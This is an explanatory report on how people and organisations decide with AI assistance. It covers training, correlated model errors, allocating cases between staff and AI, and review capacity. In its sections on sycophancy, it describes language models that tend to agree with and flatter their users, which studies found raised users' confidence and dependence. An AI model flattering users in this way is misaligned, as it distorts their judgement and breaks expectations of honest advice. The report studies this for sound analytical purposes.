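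The suggested AI-literacy course covers how machine learning works, why data quality matters, how to read performance figures, where systems fail or show bias, and what this means for patients. How much of this a doctor needs is still undefined. According to the curriculum, practical experience with a particular tool may matter more than theory.

The training phase deals with four biases. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are familiar from the experiments on reliance. The curriculum uses "anchoring bias" to mean letting something irrelevant sway a decision, as when a doctor treats normal tissue because the AI has marked an odd reflection of light as a polyp. Conservatism bias means holding on to an established belief despite new information.

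Many of the remedies cannot be taught to doctors. For automation bias, the curriculum recommends fewer on-screen alarms, a lower mental workload, training on the specific system, more transparent decisions and a better interface. Only one of these is training. Manufacturers and hospitals mostly control the others, so a doctor who knows what automation bias is still has to work with whatever alarms the system produces.

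In the last phase, hospitals should track measures such as the adenoma detection rate, and they may withdraw a system if it has unwanted effects. Mori and colleagues also suggest that a period without AI might be needed to see how it has affected doctors' own ability. One reason to track results locally is that AI raised detection in randomised trials but not in a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies from everyday practice.

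The curriculum is expert opinion, because the task force had too few prospective studies to grade the evidence in the usual way. High agreement among specialists doesn't show that the training works. Mori and colleagues also write that no study, in endoscopy or beyond, had addressed training in how to interact with AI. That claim is too strong, given the work on onboarding and the preprint co-written by Aru, but they are right that endoscopists had little research to draw on.

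None of the six statements requires a doctor to show that she can reject a wrong marking or accept a right one that she doubts. Her detection rate can't show this either, because it may fall when she ignores correct prompts, when she stops looking for herself or when her patients change. In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (2026), Lei, Marlicz and colleagues ask for explicit competencies in responding to uncertain predictions and in trusting the AI neither too much nor too little. They suggest simulations in which the doctor and the AI disagree, and would also count false alarms and the growths that appear between examinations.

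Simulated disagreement is the most useful of these additions because it would test whether doctors make better decisions. It is also feasible. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did an exercise with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application.

### When the model changes

Lessons about a system's specific errors can go out of date as soon as its owner replaces it. Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o in their summer 2025 trial and ChatGPT-5.1 in their later trial of warning lights and accuracy figures. A physician who had learned the first model's typical mistakes would have had to find out which of them the second still made.

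Other systems change more slowly. Pedersen and colleagues used version 2 of one polyp-detection program in a study that ran from late 2021 to mid-2025. Experience with such a program could stay useful for years. It is unclear how long lessons about language models last, because the studies of training did not follow people from one model to the next.

An outdated lesson can be worse than none. Suppose officers learn that the bank's model is right about only 60% of seasonal firms, while they are right about 75%. They sensibly start to ignore the model for those firms and make 15 more correct decisions in every 100. Then the bank installs a new model that is right about 95% of seasonal firms. Officers who still follow the lesson now make 20 fewer correct decisions in every 100 than they would by following the new model, while believing that they are using the system expertly.

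Some parts of a course should stay useful longer than others. Tips on prompts and lists of typical errors depend on the model, but the habit of checking a figure against its source and the ability to read accounts do not. The bank needs a way to replace the parts that go out of date. It can keep a few hundred old applications with known outcomes, run every new model on them before officers use it, and tell officers which errors have disappeared and which are new. It can then use the new errors as examples in the next round of training.

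## What changes when leaders and teams consult AI?

Leaders who consult AI have little chance to find out whether its advice is good, because they rarely make the same kind of decision twice and may wait years for the results. If everyone on a team consults the same model, their judgements lose some of the independence that makes a team's judgement better than one person's.

### Decisions without a right answer

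A credit officer decides on hundreds of similar loan applications a year, and the bank can later compare many of those decisions with actual defaults. The bank's chief executive might ask a language model whether to buy a smaller rival, a question she may face three times in her career. The outcome depends on interest rates and many other things she doesn't control, and she never learns what would have happened if she had decided differently.

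So she can hardly learn when to trust the model. Even if somebody could mark every decision right or wrong, she could learn little from ten results, because an adviser no better than a coin toss has a 17% chance of answering at least seven out of ten yes/no questions correctly. At two major decisions a year, she would need five years to collect those ten results, and the bank would probably have replaced the model by then.

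Her directors may also disagree about what the bank is for. If one wants growth and another wants safety, they can agree on every forecast and still disagree about the purchase. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the outcomes of such decisions "non-binary and contestable", because people judge them more by whether they suit the purpose than by whether they are correct.

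Evidence from medical diagnosis applies only partly to leadership decisions. A biopsy can show that a radiologist accepted a wrong AI rating, but when there is no agreed right answer, nobody can count a chief executive's errors or tell whether overriding the AI helps. The findings on how people respond to advice probably still apply, because a well-written recommendation is as easy to accept in a boardroom as in a clinic. But unlike the radiologist, the chief executive writes the question herself, chooses which documents to attach and may reveal the answer she hopes for.

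### Executives forecasting a share price

Forecasts are easier to study because they eventually turn out right or wrong. In an experiment described in Harvard Business Review in 2025, about 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

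Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that people who consulted ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the revised forecasts proved less accurate than the original ones in the ChatGPT group and more accurate in the peer group. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, while the peer group became less likely to do so. The researchers took the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence.

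But the study covered only one share, so it is close to a single test of ChatGPT's advice, however many people took part. The two groups started with similar forecasts, so the results suggest that the price came out lower than most of them expected. If so, anyone who became more optimistic was likely to become less accurate too, and the two findings are largely the same. If Nvidia's shares had soared that month, the same advice would have made the ChatGPT users' forecasts look more accurate. The decimals are also hard to interpret, because people who copy a figure from a chatbot may copy its decimals too. And the version of ChatGPT they used had no current market data.

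A larger trial, *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), looked at decisions more like the chief executive's. It compared the effects of general-purpose and agentic AI on 976 managers working on strategy. Highly educated managers became more overconfident and complacent, especially with an agentic system that reasoned much as they did. More experienced managers did not become overconfident, and they developed better strategic ideas. One possible reason is that education helps people follow a clever argument without giving them the cases that experienced managers can test it against.

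These are differences between subgroups, which are easier to find by chance than an overall effect. A plan in the AEA RCT Registry, apparently for the same research, lists three key hypotheses. They compare each kind of AI with no AI and the two kinds with each other, and none is about education or experience. The pattern therefore needs confirming before a firm decides which managers should have AI.

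### An adviser that tends to agree

AI models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. A chief executive who writes "I'm inclined to buy this bank, what do you think?" may therefore get more arguments for the purchase than if she had written that she was inclined against it.

This matters more for her than for the credit officer, because her staff already hesitate to contradict her, since she decides their pay. If the finance director keeps his doubts to himself, an AI answer that supports her view adds to the impression that nobody has any, and it also looks like an outside opinion.

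Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the purchase is a good idea. If an adviser who is right 80% of the time, whatever she believes, agrees with her, the chance rises to 86%. Now suppose that the model agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement should raise the chance only to 66%:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 66%

If she mistakes the model for the independent adviser, she will be 20 points too confident.

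Experiments show that sycophancy can affect judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were more convinced that they were right (by about 1.1 points on a rating scale) and less willing to repair the relationship (by about 0.5 points). They still rated the AI's answers as better and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to make their models agreeable.

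That kind of experiment uses an AI prompted to avoid sycophancy as its comparison, so it can't show whether people would have judged better with no AI at all. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) added a no-AI comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

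The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, producing 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from their leanings, and the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect, but even then the gap was no wider than among people who decided alone.

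Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. People had probably already thought of many arguments for their own view, so even a few on the other side could be new to them. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Confidence rose by about the same amount on tasks with and without a correct answer, but where there was none, nobody can tell whether people had good reason to feel surer.

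Participants also liked the more sycophantic chatbot less, which seems to contradict the experiment on personal conflicts. Both results make sense if people enjoy some flattery and the ordinary chatbot already flattered them enough.

These findings are reassuring about the average user, but the participants worked on short tasks that the researchers had described to them. A chief executive who is keen on a purchase may leave awkward facts out of her question, and the model's answer can't account for them. She also has more to lose than the average user if her staff become even less willing to object once they hear that "the AI agrees".

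### A colleague or a chatbot?

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can do some of what a colleague does. In 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing proposals for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing whether they came from individuals or pairs, or whether AI had been used.

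| Who worked on the proposal | Average quality, in standard deviations above the first row | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 6% |
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 10% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 8% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The benefit of AI is less certain for pairs, because the differences between pairs with and without it, in average quality (p = 0.24) and in how often they reached the top tenth (p = 0.19), could be due to chance.

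AI also made specialists' proposals more balanced. Without it, people from research and development tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

Choosing between options is the part of the experiment closest to a leadership team's work. Participants produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half of the time, while AI users, whether alone or in pairs, did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random would give 20%. The ideas that AI users picked were still better, because their ideas were better on average.

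Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have made people too fond of weak ideas, or that people find it harder to judge ideas they didn't fully develop themselves. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and participants may not have used AI to choose. But if a board asks a model for five options, its members shouldn't assume they will choose among those options as well as they would among their own.

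Among these professionals, those who used AI produced better work but were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, so AI didn't make them overconfident. Together with the results for executives and managers, this suggests that the effect of AI on confidence depends on the task and the person.

### A second opinion from a peer

A colleague can also help by disagreeing with the AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which 1,280 online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw recommendations from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, and some also saw another worker's opinion.

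In the first experiment, people who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Their accuracy didn't change significantly, and they took longer. The second experiment gave similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

The design partly explains why accuracy didn't improve. The peers who dissented most disagreed with the AI on about 14 of the 20 reviews. Since the AI was wrong on only five, at least nine of those 14 objections were mistaken. These peers were right on at most 55% of the reviews, so the experiment shows what happens when people hear many bad objections. A finance director who objects rarely and gives reasons might help more.

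In the third experiment, people could ask for a peer's second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on the AI's wrong recommendations without rejecting more of its correct ones, but only when the peers usually agreed with the AI. This result is more tentative because people chose whether to ask.

Groups may also handle AI advice better than individuals. According to Smith School of Business' *Why Humans and AI Assistants Need Relationship Advice*, groups have been more confident when overturning wrong recommendations, and their decisions appear fairer. But pairs of students in Skitka's flight simulator followed as many wrong instructions as individuals did, so a second person is not much of a safeguard if both people are looking at the same screen.

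### Three members, one model

A committee can be more accurate than its members because they make different mistakes and outvote each other's. Suppose three directors vote on yes/no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The committee is therefore right almost 90% of the time. The directors are then given access to a model that is right 85% of the time and whose errors are independent of theirs.

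| How the three directors vote | Average accuracy of a director | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses her own judgement | 80% | 89.6% |
| All three follow the same model | 85% | 85% |
| One follows the model, two use their own judgement | 82% | 91.2% |
| Each follows a different model, with independent errors | 85% | 93.9% |

When all three directors on a committee follow the same model, each director becomes more accurate but the committee becomes less accurate, because its three votes now reflect a single opinion. The committee would do better if only one director consulted the model, unless the model was more accurate than the committee's vote when all three directors decide independently.

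Shared errors also make agreement misleading. A unanimous vote is right 98% of the time when the directors judge independently, but 85% of the time when they all follow the model, which makes every vote unanimous. A chair used to trusting unanimous votes will trust them too much when the directors follow the model.

The last row of the table is unrealistic because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

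A standard formula shows how much independent information is left when a committee averages the forecasts of n equally accurate advisers whose errors have correlation r:

equivalent number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three people with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between them are equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5 independent opinions, while three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2.

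Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose at random among the wrong ones, they would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

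A committee should therefore value an adviser who makes different mistakes, even if that adviser is somewhat less accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives some support for this. A statistical method trained to combine forecasts from 15 models gave more weight to models with more independent errors, while a model's individual accuracy had almost no relationship with its weight. With only 15 models, though, the estimates of these relationships are imprecise.

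Real directors aren't fully independent either, since they read the same papers and often have similar careers, and few people follow a model on every question. But the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggests that even an ordinary conversation with a chatbot brings people with opposite leanings closer together. That may help an individual who has overlooked something, but it could also reduce the disagreement a board needs.

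### Keeping opinions independent

Several procedures could help a team use AI without losing its independent opinions. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Procedure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Each member writes down a view before talking or consulting AI | Answering first has reduced overreliance in some experiments with individuals. All the executives in the Nvidia experiment made a private forecast first, so it can't show whether this helped. |
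| A named member argues against the proposal | Lu and colleagues tested second opinions, which reduced overreliance but increased under-reliance. Their peers gave honest judgements and had no instructions to object. |
| The team talks first and consults AI afterwards | In the Nvidia experiment, talking to peers worked better than consulting ChatGPT, but no group did both. |
| One member consults AI for the whole team | The voting example supports this, but it is arithmetic and not an experiment. |
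| The team asks the AI without revealing which way it leans | Conlon and Schwardmann showed that a chatbot's arguments favour the user's leaning. They did not test hiding it. |

Writing down private views seems the best place to start because it takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on how good the AI is. It is a group version of cognitive forcing, and it also keeps a director's view from being lost before anyone hears it.

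Whether a team should consult AI before or after its own discussion is less clear. Çelebi's article recommends getting a preliminary assessment from AI and then having the team debate it. This gives the team something to criticise, but everyone then starts from the same answer. If the team talks first, its members bring up more of their own ideas, but they may settle on a decision before consulting the model and then use it only for reassurance. Everett and colleagues found that clinicians scored slightly higher when they saw the AI's opinion first, but each clinician worked alone.

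Naming a dissenter makes it easier to object, because contradicting the chief executive becomes part of somebody's job. The Smith School article mentions a proposal to give this role to an AI, which would argue against a person's first choice. An AI has no career at risk, but if the same model helped to write the plan under discussion, it may overlook the same problems again. A dissenter is more useful if she has evidence that the others haven't seen, such as what she learned from talking to the rival bank's former staff.

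The private notes are also useful after the meeting. If five directors wrote down different views and all moved towards the model's answer after consulting it, the chair can see that their agreement comes largely from one source. She can then ask each director which fact changed their mind and whether anyone has checked it.

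## Which decisions should an organisation give to people, to AI or to both?

An organisation should give each kind of case to the AI, a person or both, depending on which handles it best once people's time is taken into account. Often the best choice is the AI alone or a person alone. Having a person decide every case with the AI's answer in view can be less safe than it sounds, because people tend to combine the AI's evidence with their own badly, and a long queue leaves them little time to do it well.

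### How the final say affects effort

The division of work also changes how hard people try. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who gives the final say to either an employee or an AI. In a bank, the employee might be a credit officer who picks one of several possible deals for a firm, most of them bad. The more effort she makes, the more likely she is to learn what each deal is worth. The AI learns this with a fixed probability and no effort. The officer's favourite deal is good for the bank, but another would be better. Whoever has the final say picks a deal if they know what the deals are worth, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal.

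If the officer has the final say, her effort pays off whenever it succeeds. If the AI has it, her effort matters only when the AI has learned nothing. Her gain from learning the answer is

(1 − E × β) × b if she has the final say

(1 − E) × b if the AI has it

where E is the chance that the AI learns the answer, b is what her favourite deal is worth to her, and β is the share of b that she gets from the bank's favourite. Since β is at most 1, she never has more reason to investigate when the AI decides.

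Suppose that the bank's favourite deal is worth 100 to the bank and hers is worth 80, and that β is one half. With the simple cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use in their examples, the model gives these results:

| Chance that the AI learns the answer | Officer's chance if she has the final say | Bank's average gain | Officer's chance if the AI has the final say | Bank's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
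| 0% | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 50% | 75% | 72.5 | 50% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 84.5 | 10% | 90.8 |

The mediocre AI makes the bank worse off than no AI, because the officer's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. The bank should let her keep the final say over that AI but give it to the excellent one. These numbers exaggerate the harm, since they assume that an officer without AI always finds the answer. (One simplified formula in the paper turns the ratio of the two efforts upside down, which would make AI authority best in every case with this cost of effort. The table follows from the basic equations.)

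The model implies, oddly, that an employer may gain from choosing a less reliable AI than it could have, or one whose choices the staff dislike, because both keep staff putting in effort. It leaves out less perverse options, such as a bank rewarding its officers for careful investigation. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

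### Radiologists who misjudged the AI's evidence

Even people who make an effort may use the AI's evidence badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest specialists, since most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

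The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did make them more accurate.

The gains and losses cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt them when the AI was unsure. It also hurt radiologists who had been confident, without AI, that a patient didn't have the condition.

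Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds before

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own assessment (d). The estimates for radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, and the AI provides entirely new evidence that should quadruple the odds. Her estimate should rise to 50%, but with these weights it rises only to about 30%.

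If that were the only mistake, the AI would still help, because she would move her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough. But the radiologists also made the double-counting mistake that Amin and colleagues model, since they and the AI were judging the same X-ray. This can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a worrying shadow puts the probability at 40%. The AI's estimate is 30%. Because that is twice the usual rate, she raises her own estimate. But the AI has seen the same shadow, and if it normally gives such shadows 50%, its 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap reversed the direction of the AI's evidence.

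Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 and assumed that a false alarm costs half as much as a missed diagnosis, roughly as the radiologists' own recommendations implied. For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best for them to work with the AI on many more cases.

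Nobody has tried this division of work in a hospital, and it is based on results from a 2019 image classifier, so the percentages won't apply to other systems. In the study, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict which ones, but a later analysis by Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy well. Training people to do this might make joint review worthwhile for more cases.

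### Sorting cases by confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a division of work with online participants who judged whether statements were true. GPT-4o supplied a probability for each statement. The first stage measured how often people were right at each level of that probability. If a well-calibrated AI is 95% sure and people who see this are right less than 95% of the time, the AI should decide alone. When the AI was confident, people were right less often than the AI, so the best policy was to automate those statements and give people the rest.

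The second stage compared five policies, with a target of 2,000 participants set in a 2024 amendment to the analysis plan. Accuracy under each policy was within 1.6 percentage points of what the first stage had predicted. Automating the cases where the AI was confident worked best, and showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases then made almost no difference. When people had to make every decision, the probability clearly helped them, and a simpler three-level signal worked about as well. An organisation that must have a person decide every case could therefore start with a three-level signal.

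People made less effort when the AI was confident, as the model by Athey and colleagues predicts, but this had little effect on accuracy. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study reduced their effort much more, so a firm should measure this effect among its own staff. When the AI was unsure, its predictions harmed the radiologists' performance but not the fact-checkers'. This may be because the radiologists' information overlapped more with the AI's. The radiologists and their AI looked at the same image, while the fact-checkers' judgements were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's.

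A bank could sort its loan applications in five steps:

1. Run the model on old applications that it didn't see in training and whose outcomes the bank knows, and group them by the model's confidence.
2. Have officers decide the same applications, some with the model's recommendation and some without.
3. Compare how often the AI, the officers alone and the officers with AI were right in each group.
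4. Send new applications in each group to whoever did best, allowing for the cost of officers' time and of different errors.
5. Keep sending a few random applications from each group to someone else, to notice when the comparison changes.

The results for 1,000 applications might look like this:

| Model's confidence | Applications | AI alone right | Officer alone right | Officer with AI right | Who decides |
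|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 600 | 98% | 85% | 93% | AI |
| 80–95% | 250 | 88% | 82% | 86% | AI |
| Below 80% | 150 | 62% | 78% | 76% | Officer alone |
| All | 1,000 | 90.1% | 83.2% | 88.7% | Sorted: 92.5% |

Sorting applications between officers and AI gets more decisions right than handling them all the same way, even though each decision uses only one opinion. Officers also read 150 files instead of 1,000.

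The bank can't skip the second step and rely on the model's confidence. If officers were right on 99% of the files in the first row, those files should go to them, however confident the model is. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes the related point that one party can be put in charge of picking out "obvious" cases, but high confidence alone doesn't make a case obvious.

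Computer scientists also build the sorting into the model, an approach they call learning to defer. In a typical version, the model can either answer or pass the case to a person, and training penalises it both for its own mistakes and for passing on cases that the person gets wrong. It can then learn where people do better, even if its confidence doesn't reveal this. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best such division is computationally infeasible in general, so developers have to settle for a good one. Because the model learns the strengths of the people in its training data, the sorting may no longer suit the bank's team if half of its officers are replaced.

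A better model can remove most of the benefit of dividing decisions between people and AI. In an August 2026 version of the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy still gave people a substantial share of the statements, though much less than with GPT-4o, and it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They calculated this from the earlier participants' results and did not run a new experiment with people.

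### Breast screening in Sweden

Sorting also worked with real patients in the Swedish MASAI trial. According to Lund University, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or the usual two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, but it didn't clear any woman by itself.

The final results concern interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the figures for specificity and for sensitivity without AI come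 from epocrates. The sensitivity with AI is an estimate from the first two rows.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

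ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in workload. If workload means the number of readings, there were about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, so only a small minority had a second reader.

The trial was designed to test whether interval cancers would become much more common with AI, and they did not. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says AI also reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. But the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

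Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some may never have caused harm, and the trial's two years of follow-up are too short to show which.

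In the MASAI trial, the Swedish radiologists saw the AI's marks and the results were good. This doesn't necessarily contradict the radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues, because most of the benefit may have come from the sorting rather than the marks. The trial compared AI plus one or two radiologists with two radiologists. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, or in which it chose the number of readers but the radiologists didn't see its marks, so it can't separate the two effects. Epocrates suggests that single reading with AI may be an alternative to double reading, but the trial didn't test single reading for everyone, since the AI could still assign a second radiologist.

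### How many cases can one reviewer check?

Sorting also helps when an organisation wants people to review the AI's decisions but has too few to review them all. Suppose one reviewer has 480 minutes for 400 cases, or 72 seconds each. If a real check takes 6 minutes, she can check 80 cases, a fifth of the total.

Suppose 8 of 400 cases contain an error, and a reviewer who thoroughly checks 80 cases catches 80% of the errors in them. If she picks the 80 at random, they contain 1.6 errors on average and she finds 1.28. If she instead checks the 80 that a risk score ranks highest, and these contain half of all the errors, she finds 3.2 of the 4 on average. That is two and a half times as many, even though half of the errors are outside the cases she checks.

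She could instead spend 72 seconds on every case, a fifth of the time that a real check takes. She would then have to catch 40% of the errors to find as many as she does with the risk score. The bank can test this with planted errors. If 72 seconds is only enough to open the file, she will find fewer errors under a rule that a person must look at every case.

The table shows what happens as the bank hires more reviewers, if the other four errors are spread evenly over the remaining 320 cases.

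| Reviewers | Cases checked | Errors found with random checks | Errors found with a risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.28 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 160 | 2.56 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 240 | 3.84 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.12 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 400 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With the risk score, the first reviewer finds 3.2 errors a day and each of the other four adds 0.8. If a reviewer costs $400 a day, each error the first reviewer finds costs $125, and each additional error the others find costs $500. A bank that loses $300 from a typical error should hire one reviewer, while a hospital where an error can kill someone should hire all five.

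She should still check some low-risk cases so that she notices if the score starts to miss errors. If she spends 10 of her 80 checks on random cases from the other 320, she finds 2.9 errors a day instead of 3.2. She would also need breaks, so the bank should plan for fewer than 80 checks.

### What to have in place before deployment

The organisation has to collect the numbers for all these calculations itself, starting with how accurate its people, its AI and the two together are on its own cases. Byun and Wilder point out that comparing a model's predictions with one's own is easy, but finding out what actually happened is much harder. Measuring accuracy also takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 87% accuracy, a bank needs about 1,800 applications in each condition, or fewer if the same applications go through both. A smaller bank can detect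 only large differences, so it should be wary of a supplier's claim that its product adds two percentage points.

The bank then has to write down who has the final say on each kind of application, who may change the confidence thresholds and who may switch the system off. These rights shouldn't be permanent. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence about its performance accumulates. More simply, the bank could start by automating only the group of applications on which the AI is most confident, add the next group after six months of good results, and agree in advance on the error rate at which officers take a group back. Otherwise, the bank will have to argue about that rate during a crisis, when whoever bought the system has a reason to defend it.

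The time a proper review takes has to limit how many cases each reviewer gets. If a check takes 6 minutes and a reviewer at a bank has 400 minutes a day after breaks and meetings, the bank can promise about 66 real checks a day per reviewer. If its policy requires more than its reviewers can do at that rate, the bank needs more reviewers or a different policy.

The bank also needs a fallback for when the system is down, which is harder to provide the more work it has given to the AI. In the sorting example, officers normally read 150 of every 1,000 applications. During an outage they would have to read all 1,000, nearly seven times as many, and most would be routine files, which they no longer usually see. The bank should decide beforehand which applications can wait and which staff from other departments can help, then test the plan by switching the system off for a day.

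### Reading an override log

Managers often look at how frequently staff override the AI. A low rate may mean that people have stopped checking, that managers discourage overrides, or that the model is excellent. A high rate may mean that people are stubborn or that the model is poor and they are catching its errors. Suppose three branches each decide 1,000 yes/no cases:

| Branch | Model right on | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final decisions right |
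|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 980 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 996 |
| B | 900 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 900 |
| C | 800 | 150 | 130 | 20 | 910 |

Branches A and B have the same override rate, but A's reviewers correct nearly all of the model's errors, while B's achieve nothing. Branch C overrides far more often and gains the most from its reviewers. A 2% override target for all three branches would prevent C's reviewers from making most of their useful overrides.

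An organisation can tell these branches apart only if its log records the eventual outcome as well as the AI's recommendation and the final decision. Campagner and colleagues distinguish eight combinations, depending on whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. Few organisations would want to record the first judgement for every case, but a random sample of cases is enough, as long as it includes some where the reviewer agreed with the AI.

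### Published measures of readiness

Buying a ready-made measure of readiness would be easier than collecting all this. Such a measure is valid if organisations that score higher make better joint decisions, and reliable if independent assessors give the same organisation about the same score.

According to *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), there is no validated firm-level measure of how authority is divided between people and AI. Existing instruments ask workers how much autonomy they feel they have, or record how much of the work the technology does, but neither shows who may decide what. The paper cites a manufacturing study in which workers' sense that they could influence AI-mediated decisions best predicted their wellbeing and whether they kept using the tools. That is a good reason to ask workers how much influence they feel they have, but it doesn't show whether their decisions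 were right.

The Human Readiness Level scale has a more formal status, since the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published it as an American national standard in 2021. It has nine levels, modelled on the scale engineers use to rate how mature a technology is. The lowest levels cover early research on what users need and can do, and the highest requires successful use in operation, with continued monitoring of how people and the system perform together. Developers can use it to check whether they have neglected users while developing the technology.

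But the scale rates a system, not the organisation that buys it. A credit model could be rated at a high level and still be used by a bank whose officers have 72 seconds per file and no right to refuse its advice. The scale's status as a standard shows only that specialists agreed on the levels. Validating it for joint decisions would require evidence that independent raters assign the same level to a system and that systems with higher levels lead to fewer errors in use.

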